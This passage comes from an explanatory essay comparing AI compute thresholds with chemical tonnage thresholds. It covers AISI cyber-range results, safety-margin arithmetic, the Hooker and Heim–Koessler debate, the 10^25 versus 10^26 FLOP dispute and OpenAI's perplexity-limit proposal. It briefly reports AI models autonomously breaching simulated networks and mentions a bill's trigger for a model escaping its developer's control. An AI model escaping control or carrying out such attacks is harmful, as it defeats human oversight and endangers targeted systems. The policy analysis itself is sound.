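Open models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models can help. Open models trail the frontier in cybersecurity by only several months, so an attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards may soon be able to download an equally capable model.

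### A sudden change in hacking ability

Dangerous capability can also rise abruptly from one model to the next. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest simulated company network. Unlike an easier network that AISI had used before, this one had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

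| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer as a test. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

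The change was less abrupt on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

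A gradual improvement in a model's reliability at each step can cause a sudden rise in its success at long attacks, because an attack fails if any essential step fails. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and the model cannot retry them. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack in about 4% of attempts (0.9^30), while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes it in about 74%. Real models can retry steps and look for other routes, so these figures are only illustrative.

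Compute thresholds rely on a smooth average relationship between compute and capability. Even if that relationship holds for each step of an attack, a regulator can't determine from it how much compute makes the whole attack possible.

### Potency and amount

Tonnage measures how much of a hazardous chemical a site holds. Training compute helps determine how potent a model is, and that potency is comparable to a gas's toxicity, which determines how little of it can kill. The amount of a model in use depends on how many copies people run and for how long.

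Running a model more times can partly make up for a low success rate, much as a larger amount of a chemical can partly make up for low potency. In the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. The training compute is the same whether the attacker runs the model once or 20 times. Running time also matters within an attempt, and AISI tracks how many steps models complete as they use more tokens.

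Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so repeated attempts are cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 attacks like the one on AISI's network.

A model differs from a stored chemical in several other ways that matter for a quantity threshold:

- **Copying.** A second tonne of chlorine costs about as much to make as the first. A second copy of a model needs only storage, and hardware if someone wants to run it.
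- **Use.** Chlorine that escapes from a tank is gone from the tank, and the wind eventually dilutes it to a harmless level. A model is still there after an attack and can immediately start another.
- **Distance.** The concentration of a gas falls as it travels. A cyberattack can do as much damage on another continent as in the next street.

The harm from a model doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of copies. A thousand copies searching the same program may all find the same flaw, and one software update can then protect everybody who installs it. Defenders can run copies too. Some harms still depend on physical work. A model can help design a biological weapon, but someone has to make and release it. Nobody has measured a scaling exponent for harm against the number of copies or their running time.

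Large models also need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each, far more than the memory of a home computer. Far fewer people can therefore run such a model than can download it.

One objection to this distinction is that chemical law also combines potency with amount. The Seveso Directive sets a far lower qualifying quantity for phosgene than for ammonia, largely because phosgene is much more toxic. An operator adds up each substance's fraction of its qualifying quantity, so the total for a site is an amount weighted by potency. The weighting is crude, since nine different hazard categories have the same qualifying quantities.

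The objection is correct, but it clarifies how the two kinds of law differ. The Seveso Directive uses a substance's classification to judge potency and its mass to measure amount. The compute thresholds roughly estimate potency but do not measure amount. A chemical law designed that way would be based only on toxicity, so a laboratory with a gram of phosgene would have the same duties as a factory with a hundred tonnes.

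The American statutes come closest to accounting for amount through their $500 million revenue test, since a company with more revenue has probably sold more use of its models. But lawmakers chose that test to spare smaller companies, and it doesn't count free downloads. Training compute may also track amount indirectly, because a company that can afford a very large training run usually has enough processors to run many copies.

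Lawmakers still have good reason to consider an AI model's potency first. A gram of phosgene in a laboratory will remain a gram unless somebody makes more, and a factory takes time to build. But if someone steals one copy of a dangerous model, or its developer publishes the weights, the number of copies in use can grow as fast as people can find computers to run them.

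## What would make a quantity threshold defensible

Every quantity threshold leaves some dangerous things below the line and puts some harmless ones above it. Lawmakers can still defend one if its mistakes are rare enough, cheap enough and open to correction. Six conditions help:

1. A larger quantity makes the worst case worse.
2. Things with the same quantity differ little in danger, compared with the safety margin that lawmakers leave.
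3. The relation between quantity and danger stays the same over time, or a rule changes the number when the relation changes.
4. The company knows the quantity beforehand.
5. A threshold that is often wrong triggers only duties that do little damage when it is wrong.
6. Lawmakers publish how they derived the number.

### The worst case and the safety margin

A tank holding more chlorine can release a cloud that reaches further, so tonnage meets the worst-case condition for a single tank. It meets the condition less well for a whole site, because a cloud from one of ten separate tanks reaches no further than a cloud from a lone tank, unless the accident spreads to the others. For AI models, Zhang and colleagues found that the best scores anyone achieves rise with pre-training compute. But their tests covered general abilities, and a new training method can raise the best scores at every level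 of compute.

A safety margin allows for the differences between models trained with the same compute. Suppose lawmakers are worried about what an average developer could build with 10^26 FLOP. If they set the threshold at exactly 10^26, a model trained just below it has about an even chance of being as capable as the one they fear. The threshold has to be lower by a factor of:

margin = 10^(z × s)

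Here s is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of efficiency, and z, which comes from the bell curve, is 1.64 if lawmakers accept a 5% chance of missing such a model just below the line and 2.33 if they accept 1%. With the 41-fold spread Mertens and colleagues measured, s is 0.63, and the margin is 11-fold for a 5% chance and 29-fold for 1%. With the wider spread for hard mathematics, the margins are 29-fold and 115-fold.

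A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is therefore about right for lawmakers who fear the average model trained with 10^26 FLOP and accept a 5% chance of missing an equally capable model trained with less compute. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP gives them no margin. The margin also shrinks as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, an 11-fold margin disappears in 16 months.

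Chemical accidents vary at least as much. By the EPA's equations, 9 tonnes of bromine can reach as little as 0.6 km or as far as 18 km. But most of that variation lies below the worst case, so lawmakers who base a tonnage threshold on the worst case need little extra margin. Lawmakers have not always set thresholds this way. The petrol that exploded at Buncefield weighed less than a tenth of the lower-tier quantity for petrol.

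### Keeping the number current

A compute threshold has to be updated over time, whereas chlorine's qualifying quantities can stay the same for decades. Article 51 of the AI Act allows the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Act sets no timetable or formula for this, and the figure has not changed since the Act came into force in August 2024. California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the statute's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them.

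Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower and to raise a compute threshold. Better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But better methods and cheaper processors also bring more companies over a fixed threshold, including some with few resources. The duties then burden more companies, and supervising them costs the authorities more. These are reasons to raise the threshold, and evidence that models just above it pose little risk would be another. Changes in the number of capable attackers, or in society's ability to cope with attacks, could justify moving it in either direction.

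These arguments reflect two different aims. Lawmakers have to lower the threshold as efficiency improves if they want to keep covering the same capability, but raise it as the largest training runs grow if they want to cover only models near the frontier. Heim and Koessler put that growth at about fourfold a year. For a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, the two aims lead to very different numbers.

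| Aim | Yearly change | Threshold in August 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the same capability | Divide by 6 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Cover models equally close to the largest runs | Multiply by 4 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

After two years, the thresholds set by a frontier rule and a capability rule are 576-fold apart, and the gap grows 24-fold each year. The unchanged European threshold lies between them, so it covers more companies than the frontier rule would and misses many models that the capability rule would catch.

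Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on whether a capability is still dangerous once many people have it. A new model that can do what GPT-4 did in 2023 adds little danger now, since anyone can download a better one. Covering it is mostly a waste of effort, which favours a higher threshold. Help with making a pathogen doesn't become safer when more models can give it, so for such capabilities the threshold ought to fall. But it can't fall for long, because no authority could closely examine all the models it would cover. If it fell sixfold a year, it would drop below 10^23 in under three years, and at that level the Commission already counts nearly every language model as general-purpose. A compute threshold can provide warning of a new dangerous capability and perhaps a year or two to prepare, but it can't be used to track the capability indefinitely.

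### Knowing the quantity beforehand

An operator knows how big its tanks are before filling them. A developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens before a run starts, and can easily calculate the compute from them. Heim and Koessler consider this one of the main advantages of training compute, along with outsiders' ability to check it. A company that rents out processors knows how many its customer used and for how long, without seeing the model.

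Reinforcement learning makes total training compute harder to predict. A developer that plans 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training will cross 10^25 if later training adds more than 10^24, and it may decide how much to add only after seeing early results. Different counting methods can also put DeepSeek V3 on either side of 10^25 FLOP. For a model that close to the threshold, the counting method decides whether the duties apply. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the exact method was not critical while training runs were growing fourfold a year, but this holds only for models far from the threshold.

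### Compute as a first filter

A threshold can be wrong quite often and still be useful, if being wrong is cheap. Let p be the chance that a covered model really is dangerous, B the benefit of finding that out in time, and K the cost of the duty for each covered model. The duty is worth imposing if:

p × B > K

Suppose, for illustration, that finding a dangerous model in time is worth €1 billion and a notification costs €10,000. The duty to notify then breaks even if one covered model in 100,000 is dangerous. A ban that cost a developer €500 million would be worthwhile only if more than half of covered models were dangerous. A poor proxy for danger can therefore justify paperwork and tests even when it is not accurate enough to justify stopping a release.

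Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on this basis. They think a threshold should ensure that regulators know about potentially dangerous models and that developers do enough work to understand them. Precautionary safety measures can also depend on compute, provided that a developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. Tests of the model should then determine which measures stay in place, and most AI rules should not depend on compute. Heim and Koessler concede that some other metrics track risk better. But a first filter has to be cheap and available early, and nobody can test a model or count its users before it is trained.

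Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare three kinds of threshold.

| Threshold | Strength | Weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easy to measure and forecast early | Very imperfect proxy for risk | First filter, to decide which models need scrutiny |
| Model capability | Better proxy than compute, easier to assess than risk | Measures risk only indirectly | Main trigger for additional safety measures |
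| Estimated risk | Addresses likelihood and severity of harm directly | Estimates are highly unreliable | Help to set capability thresholds, and inform decisions |

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds ideal in principle, and other industries already use them. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a plant may not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

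For AI, the researchers recommend working backwards from an acceptable risk to a capability. An analyst first sets out the steps from the model to the harm, then calculates how capable the model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit. A simple version for cyberattack might be:

harmful attacks per year = attempts × model's success rate × share that defenders fail to stop

Suppose a regulator accepts a 1% annual chance of a billion-dollar attack, expects 50 serious attempts a year, and believes defenders would stop 99% of the attacks that the model could otherwise complete. The model's success rate can then be at most 0.01 / (50 × 0.01), or 2%, so the regulator could set the capability threshold at a 2% success rate on a realistic test network. If defenders stopped only 90%, the limit would be 0.2%.

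But nobody has reliable numbers to replace these invented ones. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, and they think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The current chemical and AI laws mostly fit this scheme, because crossing a threshold leads to closer scrutiny rather than a ban. Both regimes deal less well with hazards that their thresholds miss. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below 10^25 FLOP, but only if it learns that the model exists, and the California and New York statutes grant no similar power over models below 10^26 FLOP.

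### Publishing the derivation

Anyone can recalculate the EPA's chemical thresholds from its published index and dispute a particular step. The Seveso quantities for toxic substances in general and the AI thresholds have no similar record of how they were calculated. The AI Act contains no calculation for its 10^25 threshold. The 10^26 figure appeared in US Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, also without a calculation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put the same number into law.

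The threshold is harder to revise because lawmakers didn't state what it stands for. If they had written that 10^25 FLOP stood for the capability of the best models of 2023, officials could compare newer models with those and recalculate the threshold. Without such a statement, officials can't tell how far out of date the number is, and each side in a dispute can assume whichever meaning suits it.

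### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, argued that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. Heim and Koessler accept that some large models are harmless and some small ones dangerous, but reply that a first filter only has to select models for examination. Their reply addresses weak models above the threshold, because tests will clear them, but not strong models below it, which nobody is obliged to test.

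Hooker also expected compute thresholds to become obsolete quickly. Heim and Koessler answered that efficiency improves gradually, so regulators have time to adjust. Hooker was more nearly right. Reasoning training was introduced within months of the exchange, and in early 2025 DeepSeek-R1 matched GPT-4.5 with about a hundredth of the compute. Regulators could have responded, but no legislature or agency with a compute threshold has lowered it yet.

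Another objection is that models also improve outside pre-training, through instruction tuning, tools and longer reasoning at the time of use. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can help as much as a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but they still prefer to count only pre-training. The American statutes also count reinforcement learning, which only partly meets the objection because no threshold includes the compute a model uses to answer. Lawmakers could allow for that compute with a larger margin, but the threshold would then cover more harmless models.

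Hooker noted that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict particular abilities, so nobody can say how much compute it will take for a given danger to appear. Supporters of a filter can reply that uncertainty about what a large model can do is a reason to test it. That is a good argument for having a threshold somewhere, but not for choosing 10^25 over 10^24 or 10^26.

Finally, a single compute threshold suits some kinds of model poorly. A model trained on biological sequences may be dangerous with far less training compute than a chatbot. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for such models, much as the Seveso Directive sets a separate tonnage for phosgene. The European and state laws have no separate threshold for them. Heim and Koessler would leave specialised models to other regulation, which can work only where such regulation exists.

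Hooker recommends thresholds that change as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other measures. Heim and Koessler also want regular updates and additional metrics. They disagree with Hooker mainly on whether a crude number is worth having until something better is ready. It is probably worth having if it only triggers reports and tests.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

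In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. The draft would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That is the same threshold Europe uses, and a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

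Crossing the threshold would not by itself block a release. Independent evaluators would periodically assess the developer and its frontier models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

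On paper, this is close to the order that Koessler and colleagues recommend, in which compute determines which models evaluators examine, and the most drastic step depends on risk. However, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, and the developers may pay them. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. Proving an imminent risk in court could be very hard because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

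The draft would also be hard to revise. It would override state laws on frontier AI but never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim calls this indefensible, given how fast Anthropic itself expects AI to advance.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this reply unsatisfactory, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Cimino did promise to revise the language on state laws.

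David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the draft from the other side. In a post on 17 October, Sacks asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", but conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold, and argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

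A rough calculation shows who could reach the threshold. If a processor sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million processor-hours and costs about $14 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. A well-funded startup can afford the first, but most startups don't train large models from scratch, so the claim that "most of Silicon Valley" would reach the threshold is a forecast that assumes falling prices. If the cost of an operation halved every two years, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $3.5 million after four years, which would make the forecast more plausible.

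Sacks's claim about the frontier is more doubtful. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sacks and McCandlish could both be right, since "most" leaves room for a few very large models and other companies may train on a larger scale. But Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, the most capable model on its index in August 2025, also took less than 10^26 FLOP. A company can evidently be at or very near the frontier with models trained on less than ten times the proposed threshold.

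McCandlish's statement points to a weakness in the American statutes. Under California and New York law, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, so California's requirement to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model doesn't apply to it. Anthropic still has duties as a company if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but a developer that kept every model just below it would have none, however capable the models were.

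A threshold of 10^25 therefore looks better than 10^26 for finding models near the frontier. Sacks's point about cost is still valid, but it concerns who should bear the duties, and lawmakers can deal with that separately, as California did with its revenue test. The drawback of that solution is that a small company with an unusually efficient model escapes most of the duties.

### Other triggers

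Several other measures could replace training compute or supplement it.

| Trigger | How well it tracks danger | When a developer knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute adjusted for efficiency | Better than raw compute, if the adjustment is right | Before training, once someone has set the adjustment |
| Capability tests | Best of these, for the dangers tested | During or after training |
| Revenue or spending | Poorly | From the previous year's accounts |
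| Perplexity | Well for pre-training, not at all for later training | During pre-training, with a forecast beforehand |

"Effective compute" is a model's training compute multiplied by how much more each operation achieves than it did in a base year. Using it would repair the main fault of a fixed threshold, and lawmakers could write the formula into the law. But they would need an agreed rate of efficiency gain, and Epoch AI's 80% interval runs from twofold to 50-fold a year. Over two years, those rates would lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to anything from 2.5 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Companies would dispute the rate as fiercely as they now dispute the threshold. A law could use the low end of the range, halving the threshold every year unless the regulator published reasons to do otherwise. The threshold would still lag behind the real change in efficiency, but by less than a fixed one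 would.

Capability tests measure what lawmakers care about, and they detect gains from reinforcement learning, distillation and better data. They are also slow and expensive to build. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months on a simulated network that OpenAI's models then beat in every completed run. A test covers only the dangers its designers thought of, and a result can become outdated when somebody gives the model new tools. A regulator also can't run every test on every small model that anyone publishes. Regulators need a cheaper way to choose which models to test, which is why Heim and Koessler suggest combining capability tests with compute.

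A revenue threshold is easy to audit and protects small companies, but regulators can learn almost nothing about a model from its developer's revenue. Spending on computing would be a somewhat better measure, because it includes the processors that run finished models and the experiments that training thresholds leave out. Neither measure works for a developer that copies an expensive model cheaply and gives away the weights. Counting users comes closer to measuring the amount of a model in use, and the AI Act lists it among the criteria for designation. The Act presumes a high impact on the market when a model reaches 10,000 registered business users in the European Union. But a developer learns that number only after release, and people who download a model don't register.

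### The perplexity proposal

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the newest alternative in November 2026. Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and none would cross it until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set the next limit.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked its models' loss since at least 2019 and, since GPT-3.5, has measured it on internal code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. When loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), expects further transformative capabilities between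 0.70 and 0.68 but does not forecast what they will be.

Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit doesn't go out of date with every improvement in pre-training, because better designs and better data lower perplexity even when compute stays the same. A developer can also track perplexity during a run and stop before reaching the limit. One employee of the evaluator METR, speaking personally, judged perplexity a much better basis than compute for this reason, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

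The main weakness, according to the same blog post, is that OpenAI's published losses differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later and is far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from post-training and reasoning. Ivanov similarly concludes from open-weight models that a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, though this result may not apply to the leading companies.

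Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 180. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.72. If the other company's software splits it into 375 tokens, its loss per token is 0.48, and its model looks much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its scores. Dividing by characters instead would fix this, since both models score 0.18 per character. But the companies would still need to test on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, and any text they shared could end up in somebody's training data. An outside evaluator could test their models on a text it keeps secret.

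Kaplan, replying for Anthropic in December, welcomed the proposal but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. In oaoage's summary, a developer can also change the loss by rearranging the training or reformatting the test. And a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that developers could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

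These faults matter more for Pachocki's purpose than they would for a first filter. A developer wrongly subjected to a reporting duty loses some time and money. An error in applying a ceiling can force a developer to stop unnecessarily or let it build the system the ceiling was meant to delay. OpenAI's proposal also relies on each company measuring itself. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in OpenAI's essays, whereas Kaplan suggests evaluators who work inside the companies.

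The evidence for any particular limit is also thin. OpenAI acknowledges that the text it tests on is a small sample, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the recent sharp fall in loss is partly an artefact of measurement. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out when the figures came out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Choosing 0.70 over 0.65 as a first limit would mean extrapolating from one company's models.
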